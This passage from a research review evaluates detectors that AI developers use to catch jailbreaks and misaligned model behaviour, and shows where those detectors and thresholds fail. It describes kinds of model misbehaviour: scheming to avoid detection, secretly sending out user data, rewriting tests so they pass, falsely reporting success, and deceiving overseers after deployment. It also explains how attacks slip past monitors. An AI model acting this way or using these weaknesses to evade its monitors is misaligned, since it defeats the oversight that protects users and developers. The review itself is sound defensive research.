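|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |

The last two columns use thresholds set on real users' prompts. Vicuna's 36.9% overstates the detector's performance, because the false-alarm rate on the test prompts was 2%, twice the target.

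Among the four detectors that read a model's internal signals, the highest average share of attacks caught at the 1% target was 41.6%, by the linear probe on Llama-3. The probe learned from the same 1,600 prompts as MTK, so comparing the two shows what MTK gained by fitting its final step to harmless prompts alone. MTK did better than the probe on three of the four models at the 5% target, but the probe did better on three at the 1% target.

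Windowed perplexity comes closest to pure novelty detection. At the 1% target it caught only 9–17% of attacks on average, because many jailbreaks are fluent text. On Llama-2, however, it caught 17%, compared with 12.5% for MTK.

A false-alarm rate of 5% can be acceptable if a flag only sends the prompt to a better detector. The first screen in Anthropic's two-stage system sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second classifier, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A detector such as MTK might serve as the first screen, but any attacks it missed would never reach the second classifier.

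The re-test used published attacks, and attackers who adapt to a particular detector can often evade it more successfully. The detection rates also count attack prompts whether or not they would have worked. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge had classified as harmful, only three contained harmful information that someone could act on.

### Good ranking with almost no detection

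SAA attacks add a string of odd characters to a harmful request. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for these attacks but caught 0.2% of them at the 5% target.

Both figures can be correct because AUROC compares attacks with all harmless prompts, while the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring harmless prompts. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks because it lies above all their scores. Lowering the threshold until it flags 9% of harmless prompts would catch every attack.

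Detection of SAA rose similarly on Llama-2, from 11.4% to 100%, as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small error in setting the threshold could therefore cause MTK to miss most of these attacks.

SAA prompts might have scored so similarly because the published set repeats one request with different strings of characters. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore made 850 new prompts, each with a different harmful request. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. When they removed only the odd characters, detection rose to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, but only to 6.7% on Vicuna.

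So on the Llama models, adding strange text made the attacks appear more normal under MTK. On the three models where MTK mostly missed SAA, these prompts had fewer harmful neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts. This made their MTK ranks unusual, but not enough to cross the threshold. Windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, even at the 1% target, because the text itself is so odd.

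Other families showed the same gap between ranking and detection. MTK had an AUROC of 0.902 on Llama-2 for harmful requests translated into Zulu, but caught only 3.4% of them. Eleven of the 16 combinations of model and internal detector had at least one family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%. In other cases the ranking was poor. The linear probe's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.586, not much better than guessing, so no choice of threshold would have helped much.

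In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) report a similar gap between how well prompt injection detectors rank inputs and how well they perform at a fixed threshold. No detector they compared was best in every test.

### The choice of reference prompts

MTK picks its reference prompts at random from larger collections, using a starting number called a seed. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 50 seeds. The average AUROC changed little, but detection of particular families changed a lot. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, even when they changed only the reference prompts and kept the test prompts and the isolation forest's randomness fixed. With every seed, MTK caught less than 20% of at least one family.

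The seeds in MTK's published code ranked first by average AUROC for three models and second for the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't suggest a reason, but an operator who built a new bank would probably get somewhat worse results.

Zhang and colleagues had tested MTK with different banks and concluded that it was robust to the choice. Banks built from one harmless and one harmful collection gave a mean AUROC of 0.88 on Llama-2, with a low of 0.82. But AUROC can stay high even when a family of attacks scores below the threshold and the detector misses it.

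To find out whether the contents of the bank caused the missed attacks, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA. None of these appeared in the test. They then refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold to a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Model | SAA caught, original bank | SAA caught, new bank | Other attacks caught, original bank | Other attacks caught, new bank |
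|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, MTK went from missing nearly all SAA prompts to catching them all, but it caught fewer of the other attacks. On Mistral, the change made everything worse. As a control, the researchers replaced the same 200 prompts with ordinary harmful requests, which left detection of SAA on Llama-3 and Vicuna practically unchanged. The improvement there therefore came from the SAA-style prompts and not simply from changing the bank. On Llama-2, the control lowered detection of other attacks as much as the SAA-style prompts did, so the small loss there probably has another cause.

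An operator could add examples of each new attack to the bank, but would have to retest every other attack family each time. The bank would then contain jailbreaks, so MTK would lose its main claimed advantage, which is detecting them without examples.

The reference bank used for Llama-2 contained three badly formatted entries from a public collection, and these were often among the reference prompts nearest to SAA prompts. Across the 50 seeds, banks with more of these entries had a higher AUROC for SAA, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Replacing them with ordinary harmful requests lowered the AUROC. Part of MTK's apparent ability to rank SAA prompts on this model therefore came from accidental formatting errors in the bank.

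### Keeping the false-alarm rate under control

If thresholds from curated prompts don't carry over, an operator can set them on recent traffic instead. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe how to do this with a statistical guarantee. The operator collects n harmless conversations and chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

(false alarms + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

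where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 200 harmless conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. The false-alarm rate on new traffic will then be at most 5% on average over possible samples. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but usually catches less.

The guarantee accounts for bad luck in sampling, but it holds only if the new traffic follows the same distribution as the sample, so it doesn't cover the failure that Tehabsim and colleagues found. It also requires people or a reliable classifier to confirm which conversations are harmless, and it sets no minimum detection rate. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the same procedure caught nearly all harmful replies in one data set, where the underlying classifier had been trained for the task, and less than 80% in another.

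Traffic keeps changing, so any threshold will eventually be out of date. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests an alarm that goes off when a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores differ greatly from older ones. The alarm detected the change in 87% of tests, though these were fairly easy because the traffic changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. On a harmless mixture of questions, code and creative writing, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%, so the alarm also needs representative calibration data.

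Leong also tried giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new traffic. This method has no guarantee as implemented. It also had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers, because old and new prompts were so easy to tell apart that nearly every old example got the minimum weight.

In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) tested detectors on images, text and documents. A threshold set once for a 10% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 19.4% on later data. Balachandran's method, CDC, instead resets the threshold on the new data, which is unlabelled and may include anomalies. It estimates an upper limit π̂ on the share of anomalies and flags at most α(1 − π̂) of all items, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate.

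For example, suppose up to 50 of 1,000 items are anomalies and α is 10%. CDC flags at most 95 items, so even if every flag were wrong, it would have flagged at most 10% of the 950 or more normal items. A small correction allows for sampling error. The guarantee holds with high probability as long as π̂ is an upper limit. CDC met its target in all 1,695 tests where the data had drifted, but it typically caught only about two-thirds as many anomalies as a threshold set with labels. Balachandran didn't test it on jailbreaks.

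Some of this loss is unavoidable. If more unusual items start to arrive, they could be a new kind of harmless request or a new kind of attack, and unlabelled data can look identical in both cases. Balachandran proves that in the worst case, a method that keeps the false-alarm rate at α whichever is true can catch at most a share

α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the attacks, where π is the share of items that are attacks. With α at 10% and π at 5%, the limit is 69%. At a 1% false-alarm rate it drops to 17%. If attacks make up only 1 in 10,000 items, the limit is about 99%, so it matters mainly when many attacks arrive together.

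Updating the reference data automatically is riskier than updating the threshold. Balachandran studied detectors that add the most unusual recent items to a collection of known anomalies. When anomalies were rare and arrived in bursts, normal items soon made up more than 90% of this collection, and the average AUROC fell by 0.163. Admitting items only if they passed a test against a fixed reference sample prevented this.

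Updating a detector automatically can work well when it starts with good labels and attacks change slowly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on one month of labelled data and tested it on later jailbreaks and harmless prompts from real users. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts cut the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Most of these jailbreaks were reusable templates that spread online, so the classifier had time to adapt. Piet and colleagues expect self-training to fail on completely new attacks.

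### Recognising a new source of attacks

A different approach treats known attacks as normal and looks for new ones. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, propose a monitor called Persist-3 that reads a stream of attack prompts and tests whether a known method could have produced them. For each known method, it measures the Mahalanobis distance of a prompt's activations from that method's average and counts how many earlier prompts from the method were at least as far away. If the last ten prompts fit no known method well for three steps in a row, Persist-3 raises an alarm and sends all later prompts for stricter review.

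Qian and colleagues prove that false alarms become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises above the level typical of a known method. The proof assumes that prompts from one method are independent and that the method doesn't change during the period tested. It doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate, because the operator has to choose the threshold from data. In tests, Persist-3 raised no false alarms in 1,835 streams from a single known method and detected 46% of the unseen ones. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%.

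Persist-3 was much better at detecting methods that differed clearly from every known one. Both monitors need another detector to separate attacks from ordinary traffic first. In tests by Qian and colleagues, MTK alone blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had succeeded against Llama-2. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%, and adding the cumulative version raised it to 49.7%.

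## Alignment failures absent from the training data

The detectors tested so far mostly looked for harmful prompts, but a model can also misbehave when the user has asked for nothing wrong, for example by flattering someone into a bad decision or reporting a failed task as done. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) and tested whether novelty detectors help a guard model catch kinds of failure absent from its training data. The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with insecure code or deceptive use of tools.

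### Making sure the failures are new

Companies train guard models on so many kinds of misuse that an outside tester can't tell which kinds are missing from the training data. If a tester did find a missing kind, developers would probably add it to the next model's training data. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own monitors on data that leave out seven known kinds of failure.

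The guard models' training set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues took the prompts from hh-rlhf, had a language model reply with a chosen degree of harmful intent, and used another model to judge how harmful each reply was. These seven failures appear only in the tests:

| Failure | What happens | Odd part | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The user disguises a harmful request, for example with a cipher | Prompt | 583 |
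| Missing tools | The assistant pretends to use a tool that doesn't exist, or reports success after an error | Prompt | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | The assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to send out the user's data | Prompt | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with a security flaw | Prompt | 1,998 |
| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning plans harm and ways to avoid detection | Response | 1,006 |
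| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | Response | 2,203 |
| Controlling | The assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions | Response | 1,499 |

In the odd-response sets, the prompts come from the same source as the training data, so only the assistant's last reply is unusual.

The underlying language models' pretraining data probably included text about jailbreaks and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly from later training, so leaving a failure out of that training is a fair way to simulate an unforeseen one. To check for leaks, they had a language model search samples of the training data for each failure. For six of the seven failures, it found matches in 0.3–2.9% of the guard models' training conversations, and Feng and colleagues attribute most of these to the searching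 model's errors. For controlling behaviour, it found matches in 7.8%. Controlling behaviour is therefore the least clearly new of the seven failures, and it is also the one the guard model caught most often.

### Adding novelty scores to a guard model

Feng and colleagues fine-tune a language model as the guard model, then combine its score with scores from two novelty detectors.

The first detector uses perplexity. If a language model gives a token (a word or part of a word) the probability p, the token's surprise is −log p, and perplexity is e raised to the average surprise. Feng and colleagues fine-tune a model only on the safe training conversations, including the user's messages, so conversations unlike these should have a higher perplexity.

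The second detector uses Mahalanobis distance. It takes the guard model's activations in the final layer at the last token of a conversation, a list of numbers h. From the safe training conversations it calculates the average activations μ and a matrix Σ that describes how the activations vary together. The distance is

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

A deviation therefore counts for more in a direction where safe conversations hardly vary.

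The combined score is

S = S_guard + λ · S_novelty,

where λ sets the weight of the novelty score. Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate. When they use both detectors, S_novelty is the average of their normalised scores. None of the seven new failures influences λ, but unsafe examples do.

The combination is therefore not a benign-only detector. Even alone, the Mahalanobis detector is not benign-only, because it uses the activations of a guard model trained on unsafe examples. The perplexity detector is trained only on safe conversations, but the paper reports results for both detectors only in combination with a guard model.

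### Results at a 1% false-alarm rate

The threshold for each monitor flags 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of them. The table shows the detection rates for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024 with 9 billion parameters:

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
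| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Average in the paper | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

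For the new failures alone, using both detectors together raised the average detection rate from 31.3% to 39.2%. Jailbreaks account for more than two-fifths of that improvement. The paper's averages are higher because they also include familiar unsafe conversations, and every version caught about 91% of those.

The paper's figure of 2.7% for missing tools with the Mahalanobis detector is uncertain, because the benchmark's public results page, *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, lists 17.4%. Most of the page's other figures match the paper's.

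The improvement also depends on the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, both detectors raised the paper's average from 44.1% to 50.2%. At 0.5%, they raised it only from 33.7% to 35.5%. A monitor for rare misuse needs a false-alarm rate well below 0.5%, where the detectors might add even less. The result at 0.5% is imprecise, however, because only about 11 safe conversations lie above that threshold.

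Most of the benefit of Mahalanobis distance came from the guard model's training on harm. When Feng and colleagues took the last token's activations from the original pretrained model instead, the average over the seven failures rose by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the guard model's activations. The jailbreak detector for vision-language models depended on harmful examples in the same way.

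Feng and colleagues also tried detectors that don't need a guard model. They gave a general instruction-following model a written set of principles and asked it to rate each conversation's compliance and its own uncertainty. On Gemma 2 9B, the compliance rating caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any combination in the table, but its average in the paper was only 18.2%. On the other five models tested, it caught nothing at a 1% false-alarm rate. Some safe conversations got very low ratings, so the threshold had to be extremely strict. This method isn't novelty detection either, because the principles describe what counts as bad behaviour.

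In some of the successes in the table, the detectors may have reacted to an unusual format rather than to harm. In the audit, Feng and colleagues define a jailbreak by the form of the user's message, regardless of the reply. In one published example, the user asks in a simple cipher how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, and the assistant only describes how such systems work. The scheming conversations include a visible scratchpad in which the assistant reasons before replying. Testing the detectors on harmless requests in cipher and harmless scratchpads would show whether they react to the format, but MOOD contains neither.

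### Why a few odd tokens disappear in an average

Perplexity helped more than Mahalanobis distance with sycophancy, where flattery fills much of the reply. It did badly on deceptive tool use, where only a few tokens are unusual.

Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens and an ordinary token has a surprise of 2. If ten tokens have a surprise of 8, the average rises to 2.15. If 100 tokens have a surprise of only 3, it rises to 2.25. The mildly odd conversation therefore gets a higher score than the one with a short but very odd passage. If the averages of ordinary conversations differ by more than 0.15, the ten odd tokens won't stand out.

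Adding the perplexity score lowered the detection of hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. Feng and colleagues wanted a monitor that flags a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar, but summing the two scores doesn't quite do this. A conversation that is easy to predict overall gets a low novelty score, which can offset a high score from the guard model. Scoring short sections separately, as the windowed perplexity detector does for jailbreaks, might preserve the signal from a few odd tokens.

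### How activations lose a distinction

To study the Mahalanobis detector, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, Qwen2.5 32B, along the directions in which they varied most. Familiar conversations lay mainly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell along the same line, so they didn't look very unusual. Insecure code and deceptive tool use lay further from the line.

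Feng and colleagues' claim that the detector helped most with failures far from the line holds only for relative improvement. On this model, detection of insecure code rose from zero to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase. Detection of sycophancy rose from 55.7% to 62.2%, a gain of 6.5 percentage points, about twice the gain for insecure code.

A guard model is trained to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones, and nothing in this training makes it keep information that doesn't help with that task. If every tool call in its training data was harmless, its activations may barely reflect whether a call failed and the assistant lied about it. A conversation containing such a lie can then be new in an important way and still produce activations that look ordinary.

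Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use images to demonstrate the problem in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used Mahalanobis distance to try to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its activations for the two overlapped.

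Even when the activations contain the right information, a distance-based detector may still perform poorly. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful directions improved the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the odd images, and the best directions for one kind of odd image worsened detection of other kinds.

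This may explain why the guard model's activations worked better in MOOD than the pretrained model's, even though pretrained activations probably preserve more distinctions, most of which have nothing to do with harm. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) describes a similar trade-off in language models. Fine-tuning made changes in meaning easier to detect, but it gradually destroyed general linguistic information, which made other changes harder to detect.

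### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The guard model's activations did preserve one harmless difference very clearly. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and tested the Gemma 2 9B monitors on them, with the same thresholds as before:

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
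| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The guard model with Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all harmless conversations in Swahili but fewer than 2% of conversations with insecure code. If 1% of a million daily conversations were in a harmless but unfamiliar language, this detector would raise about 9,800 extra false alarms, roughly doubling the total. Perplexity gave most of the same improvement in detection with far fewer false alarms in Swahili.

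Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's normal data cut the false-alarm rate to 7.6% without changing the average detection rate. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms once they confirm the conversations are harmless.

A simplified calculation shows why so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose n normal conversations have a variance of σ² in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie a distance δ from the average in that direction. Adding m of them raises the variance to about σ² + (m/n)δ². The direction's contribution to the squared Mahalanobis distance becomes

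δ² / (σ² + (m/n)δ²),

which is always less than n/m. With 20 examples among 40,000, this limit is 2,000, so the direction alone can't produce a distance above about 45, however unusual Swahili was before. Typical distances in MOOD are between 50 and 100.

But the same change would also make harmful Swahili conversations look less unusual. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili, so the unchanged detection rate applies only to the original seven test sets. T3's multilingual test, by contrast, had harmful prompts in 14 languages but no matching harmless ones.

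Once Swahili counts as normal, catching harm in it depends mainly on the guard model. The guard model's zero false-alarm rate could mean that it works well in Swahili, or that it flags nothing in Swahili. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) give some reason for caution in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested 19 guards that check AI agents' tool calls, translating only the user's request. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed 1.5% of verdicts beyond the guards' normal variation, and translation into Swahili changed 4.2%. Some changes made a guard stricter and others made it miss attacks. One guard, Qwen 3.5 9B, had an attack detection rate 3.1 percentage points lower when the request was in Swahili.

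False alarms caused by Swahili are also easy to remove, because a developer can predict that people will write in other languages and a reviewer can recognise the whole category at a glance. Other harmless novelties, such as the output of a new tool or an unfamiliar programming style, are harder to foresee, so someone has to find each one among the flagged conversations and check that it is harmless. Leong's alarm for changing traffic also needed representative examples.

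Some harmless novelties also resemble the failures. If developers added ordinary code to the normal data to prevent false alarms, insecure code would probably look more normal too, because the two may differ by a single line. The detector could then miss some failures it previously caught.

### Larger models and more varied training data

Feng and colleagues report that adding novelty detection to a guard model can help as much as using one 20 times larger. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors scored 36.7% on the paper's average, against 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard alone. The small guard with detectors caught more scheming (43.3% against 24.8%) but less controlling behaviour (74.2% against 86.3%).

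The comparison fails for the Gemma 2 models. The 2-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 34.8%, below the 38.8% of the 9-billion-parameter guard alone.

All the combinations improved with model size in the Qwen family, and Feng and colleagues expect this to continue in larger models. In the Gemma family, the result for the guard with both detectors fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suggest that the largest model needed different training settings. The combined results for that model were almost identical to the guard model's own, which suggests that the rule for choosing λ gave the novelty detectors very little weight.

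Developers could instead train the guard model on more kinds of failure. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a guard on the original data plus six of the seven failures, then tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six separate guards, each trained on the original data plus one of those failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. If the single guard did better, it would have learned something from the variety itself, not just from one similar failure. These were the results for Gemma 2 9B:

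| Failure left out | Original guard with both detectors | Any of six guards | One guard trained on six failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 70.0% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.2% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 51.4% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 59.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
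| Average | 39.2% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

The single guard trained on six failures did much better than the six separate guards on hidden tool calls and scheming, but about the same or worse on most other failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that training on varied failures helps with some new ones but isn't reliable. The results also varied between models. The single guard caught 40.7% of hidden tool calls with Gemma 2 9B, but only 0.5% with Qwen2.5 32B.

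The comparison may understate the value of variety. Each of the six guards has a 1% false-alarm rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single guard flags 1%.

More varied training also raised average detection more than the novelty detectors did on all six models tested. Part of that advantage comes from the two kinds of tool deception being similar, so training on one helps detect the other. With those two and scheming excluded from the average, the original guard with both detectors did slightly better on Gemma 2 9B, detecting 55% against 52% for the guards with more varied training. Feng and colleagues didn't add novelty detectors to those guards, so it isn't clear how much the detectors would improve detection further.

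## Anomalies inside a model's own processing

A model can give an ordinary-looking answer for an unusual reason. For example, it might output that a program passed its tests either because the program works or because the model rewrote the tests so that nothing could fail. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to distinguish such cases without judging the answer. Researchers record how a model computes its answers on trusted examples, then flag any answer it computes differently. In terms of negative selection, "self" is the model's usual processing rather than the usual kind of text.

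### The normal reason for an answer

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed the idea in 2022, based on joint work with Mark Xu. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its output may be false.) In the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the model predicts the same image, but it has to predict the thief's actions to do so.

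Looking for anomalies in a model's processing differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary one abnormally. ARC hopes the method could expose a model that behaves well in training only so that it survives until deployment. When such a model began to deceive its users, the reasons for its answers would change even if the answers still looked normal.

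ARC didn't have a satisfactory definition of a "reason", but it outlined how a detector could use one. Suppose a result can come about for N separate reasons, which occur in the training data with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and bad reasons account for at most a share ε of the cases. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if

Σ_{k∈S} pₖ ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

The detector flags a new case if any plausibly good set of reasons fails to explain it. Suppose that nobody tries to steal the diamond in 99% of the training cases, guards stop a thief in 0.9%, and someone tampers with the cameras in 0.1%. If ε is 0.5%, every plausibly good set has to include the guards, because the other two reasons cover only 99.1% of cases, less than the required 99.5%. A set can leave out the tampering, so the detector flags tampering but not the guards. If ε is 1%, a set can also leave out the guards, so the detector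 flags both.

If the training data contained no attempted thefts, a clever new defence would be as abnormal as tampering. ARC acknowledges that its method might flag both equally. The podcast host Daniel Filan (2023), interviewing Xu, also describes relating these anomalies to bad behaviour as a core problem.

ARC suggests adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence keeps the diamond in place, which explains both the image and the pressure reading, whereas a thief has to fake each separately. But someone has to choose sensors that both depend on what matters, so this remedy adds knowledge about harm that the normal examples alone don't provide.

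### Alice and Bob

To test such detectors, researchers need a model known to compute answers in two ways. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. Bob's rule for addition raises the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as correct. For whether a city has more than 30,000 people, the rule gives yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. Bob's answers are often right, so they don't always reveal the rule.

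Mallen and colleagues fitted their detectors to Alice's answers on the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish Bob from Alice on the hardest quarter. This imitates cases where people can check a model's work only on easy problems. The best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95.

However, the research group EleutherAI later pointed out in its *mad research update* that a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the name. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so "Bob" was new regardless of which rule the model was using.

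*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made this shortcut harder to use with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated Bob. With Mahalanobis distance on the activations of Mistral 7B, a small open model, detection got worse or failed to improve on every task except modular addition, and it got much worse on many tasks. The names probably explain part of the earlier detectors' success.

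Some of the shortcut may remain, because the models learned all 32 names during training and their activations may show which group a name belongs to even when the group doesn't affect the answer. On modular addition, Mistral never properly learned to answer differently for Bob, yet several detectors distinguished the two groups almost perfectly. Those detectors must have been reacting to something other than a change of rule.

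### Results by model and task

Johnston and colleagues tested two kinds of detector. Online detectors learn only from trusted examples, as a monitor would have to if it were to catch a new kind of misbehaviour the first time it occurred. Offline detectors also have access to the unlabelled test examples.

The best offline method, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then finds directions in which the test examples vary more, and gives high scores to examples that lie far out along those directions. Bob's answers to a given task all follow one rule, so together they can create such a direction. EleutherAI notes that this advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a different kind. It would probably also shrink if anomalies were rare. The best features of the prompt filter T3 similarly depended on having many harmful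 prompts in the same batch.

The best online methods used the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the trusted examples are around a new point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method worked on activations. On Mistral, it worked on estimates of how much changes to parts of the model would affect a probe trained to predict its answers. These are the AUROCs for the method with the highest average in each column:

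| Task | Mistral, offline | Llama, offline | Mistral, online | Llama, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | Not given | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| City population | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| City's hemisphere | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
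| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.936 | 0.791 | 0.852 | 0.762 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic with both models, but on Llama the online method was close to guessing on everything else, partly because Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on three tasks: hemispheres, implied sentences and science questions. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded combinations without anomalous behaviour, but Llama's averages match those calculated over all ten tasks. Without those three tasks, the averages would be about 0.90 offline and 0.84 online.

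Another problem was that the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so Alice's correct answers to hard questions also looked new. The population questions had a similar imbalance, though, and the detectors for Mistral still worked on them.

Llama did follow Bob's rule on the population and sentiment questions, but the online method still missed it. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* called the results discouraging, because a model could develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that these methods don't reliably detect. Success depended largely on the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, divided by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. But calculating the ratio requires examples from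 Bob, so an operator with only trusted data couldn't use it to predict whether a detector would work.

Christiano's proposal was about how a model produces its answers, but many of the detectors used only activations. The team therefore also estimated how the final answer would change if they replaced the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words, with that head's average output. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, none of these more mechanistic methods consistently beat the simpler ones, though they sometimes succeeded where activations failed. For implied sentences on Mistral, one reached an AUROC of 0.96, while the same scoring rule on activations reached 0.51.

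Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use would need better detectors and more realistic tests. EleutherAI has since made the work a lower priority.

The results also don't include detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. Mallen and colleagues had warned that a threshold would be hard to set, because a detector fitted to easy questions has to accept correct answers to hard ones as normal. When the team plotted Mistral's activations on the population questions, Alice's hard questions were far from her easy ones. A threshold based on easy questions could therefore raise many false alarms on hard ones, even where the AUROC is close to 1.

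### Features that never respond to trusted examples

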